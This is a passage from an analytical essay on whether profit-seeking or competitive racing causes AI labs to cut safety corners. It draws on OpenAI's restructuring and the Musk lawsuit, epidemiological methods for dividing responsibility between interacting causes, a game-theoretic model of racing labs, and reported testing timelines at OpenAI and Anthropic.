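In the email that ended the talks, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions, and had not pushed back on control because they thought their shares were good enough. If this is true, their motives changed within about two months. They had started to consider a for-profit company because they needed computers, but the prospect of owning part of it came to affect their judgement.

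Brockman's private notes support this. According to the judge's January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), he wrote in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". These notes are better evidence of what he wanted than any email to a donor, because he wrote them for himself. They show that he wanted money, but not that he wanted it more than OpenAI's success.

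In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes to show that Musk had quoted them selectively. In one extract, Brockman ranked a for-profit company with suitable controls above a well-funded non-profit, and both above quitting to start something new. OpenAI says that he and Sutskever would have accepted a non-profit if it could raise enough money. But in the same notes Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders expected a shortage of capital, but lack of money wasn't yet slowing them down. This makes it more plausible than OpenAI's account suggests that the desire for money influenced their choice.

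OpenAI could also lose donations by becoming a company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, reported that one donor disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. But by January 2018, Brockman had found "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments" among the same people. This greater willingness to invest than to donate is probably the strongest reason a lab that needs billions becomes a company, whatever its founders want.

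Musk didn't think donations could pay for the race either. That month he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and fund itself from Tesla's revenue, and Musk agreed. Karpathy had also considered turning OpenAI into a business, but he warned that building a product would "steal focus from AI research" and that investors might push the lab in the wrong directions. Under the Tesla plan, OpenAI wouldn't have had to find its own customers, but it would have depended on Tesla's car sales.

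Musk left the board in February 2018. In December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### From a capped profit to ordinary shares

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit, which kept control of the company. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI had not been able to raise enough as a charity. It planned to concentrate on research first and work out how to make money once it had built safe AGI, though it was open to some licensing income before then.

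A cap on returns leaves much of the profit motive intact, because it doesn't reduce what investors receive until they reach it. An investor whose return is capped at $20 billion wants the first $10 billion as much as an ordinary shareholder does. The cap does make risky bets on very large returns less attractive. A 50% chance of $60 billion is worth $30 billion to an investor without a cap but only $10 billion to one capped at $20 billion, so the capped investor would prefer a certain $15 billion.

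Microsoft became the main investor. The judge's order lists the terms:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| **2021** | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| **2023** | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

OpenAI capped later investors' returns at a lower multiple of their investment, as it had said it would. But if the yearly increases in the 2023 agreement compound, the cap in that agreement doubles about every four years.

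The 2019 agreement also gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI couldn't make the model open source. Three years earlier, OpenAI had refused even to promote Microsoft's software. By 2019 it needed Microsoft to build it a supercomputer, so it was in a much weaker position to refuse such terms.

In February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted to deal with the problems of OpenAI's unusual structure "as we become a more commercial effort". One aim was to remove the non-profit from formal control. Instead, in 2025, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit still controls it, according to OpenAI, and in January 2026 held shares in it worth about $130 billion. Other investors received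 ordinary shares, without the old cap on returns.

Investors pushed OpenAI to restructure. The Japanese company SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to do so by the end of the year. OpenAI's management had wanted a simpler structure for years, so SoftBank's terms may have hurried the change more than they caused it.

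### What the trial decided

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported on 18 May that, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether its founders had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. The trial therefore didn't establish why OpenAI changed its structure, though it put a good deal of evidence on the record.

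The parties' statements in court deserve more caution than their writing from 2017. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against DeepMind. This is consistent with Sutskever's emails, but it was also the most respectable explanation OpenAI could give. Musk said the others had stolen a charity, yet in 2017 he had been willing to turn OpenAI into a company himself, provided he controlled it. OpenAI accused him of suing to help xAI, the rival lab he launched in 2023.

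Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Anything that now slowed OpenAI enough to cut its value by a tenth would cost him about $3 billion. The size of his stake is weak evidence of his motives in 2017, when he couldn't have known how much it would be worth.

Musk said he would appeal. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language article *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, by 10 August he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the court had not issued the separate final judgment he had requested in order to appeal. His antitrust claims were still pending. In June, the judge had doubted whether they could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI.

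### Whether labs that don't earn money drop out

OpenAI's history might only show that its founders were easily tempted, but some people make a more general argument that doesn't depend on anyone's character. Staying at the frontier costs more than donors will give, and most of those who can pay are investors or large technology companies that want a return. If a lab doesn't promise one, they can fund a rival that does. Labs that refuse to seek profit fall behind, so the labs at the frontier are the ones that seek it, even if none of their founders cared about money.

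In this selection argument, the remaining labs seek profit because those that didn't dropped out. But the threat of dropping out can also change a lab that stays in the race. OpenAI's founders, for example, changed its structure because they expected to fail otherwise.

The events of November 2023 suggest how strong this pressure can be. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and almost all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board. The board had legal control of the company, but it couldn't keep the researchers or replace Microsoft's computers. Loyalty to Altman must also have mattered, and many of the staff owned a share in the company's profits, so this wasn't purely a victory for investors.

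A lab has to maximise profit only if its rivals keep raising the cost of competing until it equals the most the lab can earn. The usual argument, that only profit-maximisers survive, is therefore too strong. Suppose that keeping up costs $10 billion next year, and that a lab can earn $12 billion if it tests its models fully or $15 billion if it cuts the tests. A careful lab earns less than it could, but enough to stay in the race. If its rivals cut their tests and each spend the whole $15 billion on training, keeping up costs $15 billion, and the careful lab can't afford it unless someone covers the $3 billion difference.

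A lab's need for revenue also depends on where its money comes from. Google DeepMind has stayed at the frontier without ever having to fund itself. Karpathy pointed out in 2018 that Google's parent company had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could easily afford a lab that might be spending $500 million a year, even if the lab earned nothing. A lab with a rich parent can do without revenue as long as the parent still wants what it produces.

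DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that gives away its models, is a counterexample to the claim that a lab must earn money to compete. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. He said in a 2024 interview that his problem was American restrictions on advanced chips, not money. So investors had little influence on DeepSeek when it became widely known in early 2025, and it had made little effort to earn money from its models.

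DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample to the claim that a lab must earn money to lead, because its models have mostly been a little behind the best American ones, and following costs less than leading. High-Flyer also exists to make money, even if its owner chose to spend some of that money on research.

Sutskever set up perhaps the most direct test of whether racing makes a lab seek profit. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it $1 billion that year and $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In a 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the company could compete in research because other labs used much of their computing power to serve customers.

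So a lab can raise billions without revenue, which rules out the simplest version of the selection argument. But Safe Superintelligence had not released a model by the end of 2025, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was near the frontier. Its investors also expected a return. Having no customers frees a lab from pressure to launch products, but it may make the lab more dependent on investors' belief that it can still win.

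These cases support the narrower claim that a race makes a lab depend on whoever can fund it. Often that is an investor who wants a profit soon. A lab funded by a parent company, a rich founder or a government may be freer to ignore profit for a time, but only while the funder can afford the rising cost of competing. Nobody knows how many funders could do so without a return.

### What came first and what keeps it going

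In OpenAI's case, racing came before profit-seeking. The founders wanted to beat Google while OpenAI was still a charity, and they decided to form a company when they concluded that the charity couldn't keep up. The emails show this about as clearly as emails can, although the notes from 2017 show that the wish for money appeared early.

However, the order of causes depends on where the story begins. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 with profits from advertising and presumably hoped to make more, so one could say that profit-seeking produced the lab that OpenAI was racing against. But DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI when Google bought the company, so someone who starts the story with them could put the mission first again.

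A lab's reasons for racing can change. OpenAI began seeking profit to pay for the race, but it now has shareholders who expect a return and staff whose wealth depends on its value, which gives it another reason to race. If Google gave up on AI tomorrow, the fear that led to OpenAI's founding would be gone, but the investors would still want a return. They would also still want OpenAI to beat its other rivals, at least if the market is winner-take-all.

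The reverse can happen at a lab founded to make money. If its staff come to believe that a rival would use AGI badly, they may keep racing even when the expected profits no longer justify the cost. Either lab's founding documents would be a poor guide to its present motives. Its behavior would be better evidence when pleasing investors conflicts with staying ahead of a rival, for example when a launch would bring in revenue but show competitors how to catch up.

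## Whether responsibility can be divided between the two causes

Even if we knew exactly how a lab would behave with and without each cause, we might not be able to say how much of a safety shortcut was due to profit-seeking and how much to racing. This table uses invented numbers for the chance that a lab takes a shortcut before a launch.

| | Not racing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Not seeking profit** | 5% | 10% |
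| **Seeking profit** | 10% | 60% |

Together, the two causes raise the chance by 55 percentage points, from 5% to 60%. If the lab stopped seeking profit but kept racing, the chance would fall to 10%, a drop of 50 points, or 91% of the rise. If the lab stopped racing but kept seeking profit, the chance would also fall to 10%. Each cause therefore seems to account for 91% of the rise, and the two shares add up to 182%.

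The arithmetic is right, but it counts most of the danger twice. Each cause alone adds only 5 points. The other 45 appear only when both causes are present, so removing either one removes them. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the combined effect of two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

The same problem arises in medicine. Rothman and Greenland's *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005) gives a hypothetical example in which head and neck cancer occurs each year in 12 per 100,000 people who smoke and drink, 3 per 100,000 who only drink, and 4 per 100,000 who only smoke. If the people who do both had never smoked, 9 of their 12 cases would not have occurred, so smoking is responsible for 75% of them. By the same reasoning, alcohol is responsible for 67%, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

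Such shares need not add up to 100%, though people often assume they must. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because a single case of cancer can have several causes. Likewise, even if 91% of the rise in shortcuts depended on racing, more than 9% could depend on profit.

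### Averaging over both orders

The shares do add up if the causes are removed one at a time and each is credited with what its removal saves at that stage. Removing profit-seeking first saves 50 points, and then removing racing saves the last 5. In the opposite order, racing gets 50 points and profit-seeking gets 5. Averaging over both orders gives each cause 27.5 points, which economists call its *Shapley value*. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, used the same kind of average to divide stroke risk among ten factors, including smoking, diet and high blood pressure.

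This average is what someone could expect to save by removing profit-seeking, 27.5 points, if they planned to remove both causes and tossed a coin to decide which to remove first. Averaging is a reasonable way to divide a total among many causes when nobody knows in what order people will deal with them. But removing profit-seeking saves 50 points if the lab is racing and 5 if it isn't, so the average doesn't match either situation in the table.

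The even split also comes from the method, which gives each cause the 5 points it adds alone plus half of the 45 that need both. Nothing in the table shows that half is the right fraction.

The result also depends on how many causes are counted. Racing requires both a rival and a first-mover advantage, and an analyst could list these as separate causes that have no effect without each other. With three causes and six possible orders, profit-seeking's average would fall from 27.5 points to 20, and each part of racing would get 17.5, even though the lab's behavior would be unchanged in every situation.

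It is more informative to leave the shared part undivided and report 5 points for profit-seeking alone, 5 for racing alone and 45 for the combination. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a similar method for illnesses, giving each class of combined causes its own share so that the shares total exactly 100%. The three-part split describes the table well, but it doesn't provide a single percentage for profit-seeking.

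### The problem in Gan's model

The same difficulty appears in Gan's model of three labs. The labs are in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A lab that uses more reaches the end of the period sooner but has less time to learn how to make each stage safe. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three have at stake.

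A lab keeps delaying only while another month of delay removes enough danger to be worth the wait. Gan calls this minimum reduction in danger the *hurdle*. With a hurdle of 1% a month, each month of delay must lower the *cumulative hazard*, a measure of total danger, by at least 0.01, or about one percentage point of probability when the danger is small. A lab with a high hurdle gives up very little speed for safety.

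The hurdle for a racing lab is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The discount rate, *r*, is the share of a reward's value that the labs lose for each month they wait for it. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month. If a *common rule* set one limit on pace for every lab, the hurdle would be just *r*, because all the labs would arrive together and going faster would not improve anyone's chance of winning.

There are three labs (*N* = 3). A lab that chooses its own pace counts its own loss from a catastrophe but ignores the other two labs' losses, which make up two thirds of the harm its speed does to the labs. A danger therefore has to be three times as large to influence the lab as much as it would if the lab counted all three losses. This raises the hurdle from *r* (0.25%) to *Nr* (0.75%), and the extra 0.5 percentage points are the hazard externality. The calculation doesn't include harm to the public.

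The rest of the formula describes the contest. The contest sensitivity is κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Each lab can take the prize from *N* − 1 rivals. The last term, π, is the prize's share of the combined value of the prize and the businesses the labs keep whether they win or lose. Gan assumes the prize is worth as much as all three businesses together, so π is 50%.

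Multiplying 0.075 by 2 and by 50% gives 7.5% a month for the contest. The total hurdle is then about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

In this formula, κ describes racing, meaning how strongly speed affects who wins, and π describes the prize. Because the formula multiplies them, the contest adds nothing if either is zero.

Gan worked backwards from an assumed pace instead of measuring κ. If the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3%. Labs that accept no further delay must have a hurdle that high. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of it, so the contest must account for the rest. This calculation sets the product of κ and π at 0.0375 but doesn't determine either one separately.

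| Prize share, π | Contest sensitivity, κ | What a one-year lead does to a lab's odds against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0.15 | Multiplies them by 6.0 |
| **50%** | 0.075 | Multiplies them by 2.5 |
| **75%** | 0.05 | Multiplies them by 1.8 |

Labs would go at the same pace in all three rows. They could be hurrying because a modest prize depends heavily on arriving early, or because an enormous prize depends on it slightly. No one could tell which, even from a perfect record of their pace. If the prize is profit, this is a precise version of the problem of separating profit-seeking from racing.

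The number of customers a lab loses when a rival overtakes it could help estimate κ, and the price investors put on the likely winner could help estimate π. But even someone who knew both values could not divide their product into a part due to each. In Gan's model, halving either κ or π reduces the share of computing power that labs spend on research from 50% to about 8%. Equal proportional cuts to either number always have equal effects, so comparing those effects can't show that one number matters more.

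Gan calls the prize commercial, but the formula includes only how much the labs value winning compared with what they keep whether or not they win. Three labs that each wanted AGI to reflect their own ideals would go just as fast as three commercial labs if they valued winning as much.

Money also enters the formula outside the prize. Impatience for revenue raises a lab's *r*, which makes it faster. But the value of the business it would lose in a catastrophe makes it slower, much as a valuable licence could make a bank careful. If the labs' businesses were worth twice as much and the prize stayed the same, π would fall to one third and the hurdle to about 5.8%. A stronger desire for money can therefore make a lab faster or slower, depending on where it enters the formula.

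### Gan's own division

Gan divides the danger between the contest and the hazard externality rather than between racing and profit-seeking. The table shows the model's results with both the contest and the externality, with each alone, and with neither.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contest and hazard externality** | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
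| **Contest only** | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Neither (a common rule)** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing both the contest and the hazard externality lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which is about 91% of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the reduction.

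The order matters because the two forces interact. Compared with a common rule, the contest alone would add 2.5 points to the hurdle and the hazard externality alone would add 0.5, but together they add 8. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives everything it gains from speed, including its better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

The labs in the model compete for profit, and a lab that cared only about prestige would still ignore its rivals' losses. The contest's 65% therefore should not be read as racing's share, with the remaining 35% as profit's.

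The inputs are also illustrative. The 18-month takeoff period at full speed and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the discount rate, the prize share and the labs' pace, and notes that the result is not an estimate for the real industry. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share is 69% or 20%, depending on the order, and 44% on average. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain the assumed pace without the contest.

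So the share depends on how dangerous AI is, which is one of the most disputed questions in the field. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers while developing AI, which is a large part of what profit-seeking usually means.

### When a division makes sense

Biologists have had a similar argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, nobody could sensibly work out who contributed more by comparing the amount of mortar in the wall with the amount of brick. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact to produce a single event, nobody can say how much of the event each one caused.

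The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) begins his essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, with a case in which responsibility can be divided between two causes. A physicist can say whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity by calculating the gravitational force from Newton's law and the electrical force from Coulomb's. This works because neither force depends on whether the other is present, and the total force is their sum.

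Responsibility could be divided between profit-seeking and racing if each always added the same amount to the chance of a shortcut. Suppose that profit-seeking added 10 percentage points and racing added 40. The chance would be 5% with neither, 15% with profit-seeking alone, 45% with racing alone and 55% with both. Profit-seeking would then be responsible for 20% of the rise and racing for 80%, whichever was added first. Asking for a percentage can make sense, but it assumes that the effect of each cause doesn't depend on the other.

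This assumption is doubtful for AI labs, especially if the prize is money. In the earlier example of two firms with a perfect test, neither the desire for money nor the competition alone would have made them skip the test.

Responsibility still can't be divided if effects are multiplied instead of added. In Rothman and Greenland's example, alcohol triples the rate of cancer and smoking quadruples it, and each does so whether or not the other is present, so the two don't interact when effects are multiplied. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to writing up medical research, accepts both ways of measuring an effect. But the choice between them doesn't change how many people would have avoided cancer if they had not smoked. Multiplying also doesn't help with the first table, where each cause alone doubles the chance of a shortcut. If the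 effects multiplied, both together would raise it to 20%, but in the table they raise it to 60%.

Responsibility may still be divisible across many decisions. If a lab skipped three tests purely to save money and one purely because a rival had launched, it would be fair to say that profit-seeking caused three quarters of its skipped tests. This method works only when each decision has a single cause, and it doesn't measure how dangerous it was to skip each test.

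Courts sometimes have to divide damages even when the causes interact. Strassfeld's law review article *Causal Comparisons* considers whether judges could do this by asking which cause was more important, and begins with the several things that "more important" can mean. A court can choose one meaning and order each defendant to pay a share, but this is partly a decision about what is fair. Profit-seeking and racing are also not two defendants, since the same people at the same lab may be doing both.

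### When profit-seeking starts the race

The hope of profit also attracts rivals, so profit-seeking causes some of the races that it then makes more dangerous. Statisticians call this *mediation*, because part of the effect of profit-seeking comes through racing. This link was left out above, where each cause could be present or absent without affecting the other.

Suppose that labs end up in a race 80% of the time if they seek profit and 20% of the time if they don't, and that the chances of a shortcut are otherwise those in the first table. A lab that seeks profit then takes a shortcut 50% of the time, compared with 6% for one that doesn't. The difference is 44 points. A method discussed by Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, splits it into four parts:

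| How profit-seeking raises the chance of a shortcut | Points |
|---|---|
| **It tempts the lab even without a race** | 5 |
| **It makes a race more dangerous that would have happened anyway** | 9 |
| **It starts a race and also makes that race more dangerous** | 27 |
| **It starts a race that would be somewhat dangerous even without a profit motive** | 3 |

The largest part, 27 points, requires profit-seeking both to start the race and to combine with it to produce shortcuts. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that this part can be informative, though they say statisticians often treat it as a nuisance. Here it shows that most of the effect of profit-seeking comes from races that would not have started without it. Someone could attribute the 27 points to profit-seeking because it came first, or to racing because the shortcuts would not have happened without the race.

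An effect can depend entirely on two causes acting together. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Because neither does anything alone, the drug's direct effect and its indirect effect through the protein are both zero, even though the drug works.

Mediation also complicates the average over both orders. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a better diet can prevent strokes both directly and by lowering blood pressure, and that the usual calculations leave out the second effect. Similarly, removing profit-seeking saves 44 points if some races then never start, but a calculation that kept the number of races fixed would understate the saving as 41.

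### When each cause strengthens the other

A lab may enter a race for reasons other than profit, take investors' money to keep up, and then race partly to earn those investors a return, as OpenAI did. When racing and profit-seeking reinforce each other like this, the effect of removing either one would depend on when it was removed.

Suppose that a lab with no interest in money enters a race and has a 10% chance of taking a shortcut at each launch. Five years later it has investors to satisfy, and the chance is 60%. If the race had never started, the lab would never have needed investors, and the chance would be 5%. If the race ended now, the lab would still have investors, and the chance would be 10%. Racing therefore accounts for 55 percentage points of the risk compared with never having raced, but 50 compared with stopping now.

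The history matters more for profit-seeking. If the lab lost interest in money today, with its computers already paid for, the chance of a shortcut would also fall to 10%. But if it had never taken investors' money, it might have fallen so far behind that it had no advanced model to launch, leaving nothing to compare with the real launch. A rival might still have launched something similar.

### When another prize would have been enough

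Interaction makes the shares of the causes add up to more than 100%, but they can add up to zero when either cause would be enough alone, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose a lab wants both money and prestige, and either desire would be enough to make it race. The chance of a shortcut is 5% if it wants neither and 60% if it wants one or both. Removing only one desire leaves the chance at 60%, because the other would still make the lab race, so each desire's share is zero.

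The average over both orders is 27.5 points for each desire, as in the first table. In either order, removing the first desire does not lower the risk, and removing the second lowers it by all 55 points. The average is therefore the same for a lab that would become much safer if it stopped caring about money and for one that would not change at all.

Gan's formula implies something close to this for labs with two prizes. Suppose they valued fulfilling their missions as much as the commercial prize, so that winning was worth twice as much to them. They would then spend as much computing power on research as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 81%. Removing the commercial prize would lower it only to 75%, but removing both prizes would lower it to 12%. Money could therefore be a powerful reason to race, and yet removing it could reduce the risk only a little if labs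 had another reason.

Statistics about many labs might not reveal overdetermination. Suppose one lab skips a test if it wants either money or prestige, while another skips it only if it wants both. If both labs want only money, or both want only prestige, one of them skips the test. If they want money and prestige, both skip it. The totals would be the same if one lab responded only to money and the other only to prestige. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes this problem for two people exposed to two causes of disease, where the effects seem to add up in the totals even when they don't add up for either person.

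### Questions that have answers

A factor is a *but-for cause* of a shortcut if the shortcut would not have happened without it. Asking whether profit or racing was a but-for cause doesn't require dividing the interaction between them. If a lab cancels a test, one can ask whether it would have run the test if no rival had been about to launch, and whether it would have run it if no investors had been waiting. Both answers can be yes. There may not be enough evidence to answer either question, but a memo or a witness might supply it.

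In the first table, labs that are both racing and seeking profit take 60 shortcuts in every 100 launches. Of those 60, 50 would not have happened without profit-seeking, 50 would not have happened without racing, and at least 45 needed both. So the chance that profit-seeking was a but-for cause of any given shortcut is 83%, and the chance for racing is the same. These chances don't have to add up to 100%, because the same shortcut can have both but-for causes.

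This calculation assumes that neither cause ever prevents a shortcut. If profit-seeking makes some labs more careful, removing it would prevent more than 50 shortcuts but also cause some new ones, for a net reduction of 50.

One can also ask what explains the differences between labs. Rothman and Greenland describe a kind of fowl that grows yellow shanks only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that strain, feeds some birds white corn and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each farmer has correctly identified what causes the differences within his own flock.

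Similarly, someone who compared labs in the same race but with different owners might find that profit-seeking explained why some took more shortcuts, while someone who compared companies with equally demanding shareholders, only some of them in a race, might find that racing did. With the numbers in the first table, both would find a difference of 50 points, and their findings would not contradict each other.

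Such findings don't show how important a cause is in general. Lewontin criticized the *analysis of variance*, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its possible causes, because the result depends on which genes and environments the population contains. If every leading lab sought profit equally, profit-seeking would explain none of the differences in risk-taking between them, even if every one would be much safer without it. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that one factor can be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, but argues that the method is badly suited to measuring this.

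A government usually most needs to know which change would reduce the danger more. In the first table, ending either cause completely would reduce it by 50 points, so the choice depends on what each policy would cost and how well it would work. A policy that kept nine in ten labs out of the race would reduce the danger by 45 points on average, while one that removed the profit motive from half the labs would reduce it by 25.

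After one policy has succeeded completely, the other would reduce the danger by only 5 points. The order matters here, as it did for the average, but a government knows which policies are already in force, so it doesn't have to average over orders that will never happen. If it knew only that profit was responsible for half of the danger, it could not tell whether removing the profit motive would reduce the danger by 50 points or not at all.

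## What the decisions of AI labs show about their motives

Outsiders rarely have a memo or a witness to explain why a lab cancelled a test, but they can see many of the labs' decisions. The decisions that reveal the most about motives are those in which a lab had to choose between making money and staying ahead.

### What would tell the motives apart

Most of a lab's decisions don't show whether it is seeking profit or racing, because the same choice brings in revenue and improves its technical position relative to its rivals. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Labs will have to earn a profit on that investment, she writes, "which means outpacing competitors". If she is right, a lab that launches a better model a month early both pleases its investors and improves its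 place in the race, so we can't tell from the early launch which motive was behind it.

A decision is better evidence of a lab's motives when the lab must choose between revenue and its rank among competitors. Suppose a lab has fifty engineers who could either build an advertising system or improve its next model. If it wants money soon, it will probably build the advertising system, and if it mainly wants to stay ahead, it will improve the model.

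The timing of a shortcut can also be evidence of racing. A lab that only wants to start earning sooner has the same reason to skip a test in any week, while a racing lab has an extra reason in the week before a rival's launch. But labs launch products so often that coincidences are common. If rivals launch something every ten days, seven days in ten fall within three days of a launch. Close timing is therefore weak evidence unless someone can show that the lab moved its launch because of the rival's.

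A lab's decision to hold back can show its motive if it means giving up revenue or the lab's position in the race, but not both. A lab that turns away paying customers while training at full speed loses money but keeps its position. If it stops training but continues to sell its existing models, it risks falling behind but loses little money at first.

The most profitable choice depends on how far ahead a lab looks, which weakens all of these tests. In a winner-take-all market, a high rank today means more revenue in five years, so a patient owner who cared only about money would often choose rank over immediate revenue. Choosing rank is evidence against a desire for quick money, but it doesn't distinguish a patient profit-seeker from a lab racing for prestige or a mission.

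### Shorter tests for GPT-4o and o3

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough, but that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the team member was right, this was at most a mild safety shortcut, since OpenAI finished its tests but would have preferred more time.

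OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date would have suited a lab racing its rivals, but a lab that only wanted revenue would have had no reason to prefer it to the following week. However, the newspaper's account of the testing doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date because of Google. OpenAI also made GPT-4o free to use, which fits a contest for users better than a wish for quick revenue, though some free users later become paying ones.

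In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

The shorter tests are consistent with racing, because OpenAI had no close rival when it tested GPT-4 and several by the time it tested o3. But its sales had also grown enormously, so each week of delay cost it more. In Choi and colleagues' model of a single developer, the firm becomes more willing to skip a test as its profit per period rises, even without rivals. Since competition, revenue and automation all increased over the same two years, the trend alone can't show which of them shortened the tests. The sources' explanation supports racing as the cause, but people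 who run tests don't necessarily know why executives set a deadline.

### When OpenAI put its lead before revenue

OpenAI faced a more direct choice between revenue and its position relative to competitors in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3, a strong competitor to OpenAI's models, two weeks earlier. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, saying that OpenAI had to improve ChatGPT and would postpone other projects, including advertising.

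The memo is fairly good evidence that Altman put OpenAI's position ahead of its immediate revenue. Most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so a company that wanted money quickly would have gone ahead with the advertising. OpenAI instead moved staff to the product that was losing its lead, as a racing company would. But it began testing advertisements early in 2026, so it gave up little of that revenue.

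A patient profit-seeker could easily have made the same decision. Suppose that two months of advertising would have earned $200 million, and that OpenAI expected to make $100 billion from ChatGPT's users over the next decade. Postponing the advertisements would pay for itself if it kept 0.2% of that $100 billion from going to rivals. The memo is also not evidence of a safety shortcut, because it was about product quality, and a lab can improve a product without testing it less.

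According to Hindustan Times, a rumour about Anthropic prompted OpenAI's work on a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. This makes the work better evidence of racing than two launches in the same week. If OpenAI had wanted only the publicity or the scientific value, it could have started whenever it thought the result was worth the computing power.

OpenAI could still have been motivated by money, since it might have worried that investors would think Anthropic was ahead. The episode mainly shows how quickly news of a rival can change what a lab works on. A lab that reacts this quickly might also cut a safety test short when a rival is about to launch, but the newspaper's account gives no sign that OpenAI skipped one to get the proof.

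### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more dangerous. It used to include a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

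A lab that cared only about making money in the near term would decide whether to pause based on how much revenue it would lose, while a racing lab would decide based on the size of its lead. If a lab with a six-month lead pauses for two months, it loses two months' sales of its next model but stays ahead. A lab with a one-month lead that did the same would also fall behind. Anthropic's new policy treats these two situations differently, although the immediate loss of revenue is the same.

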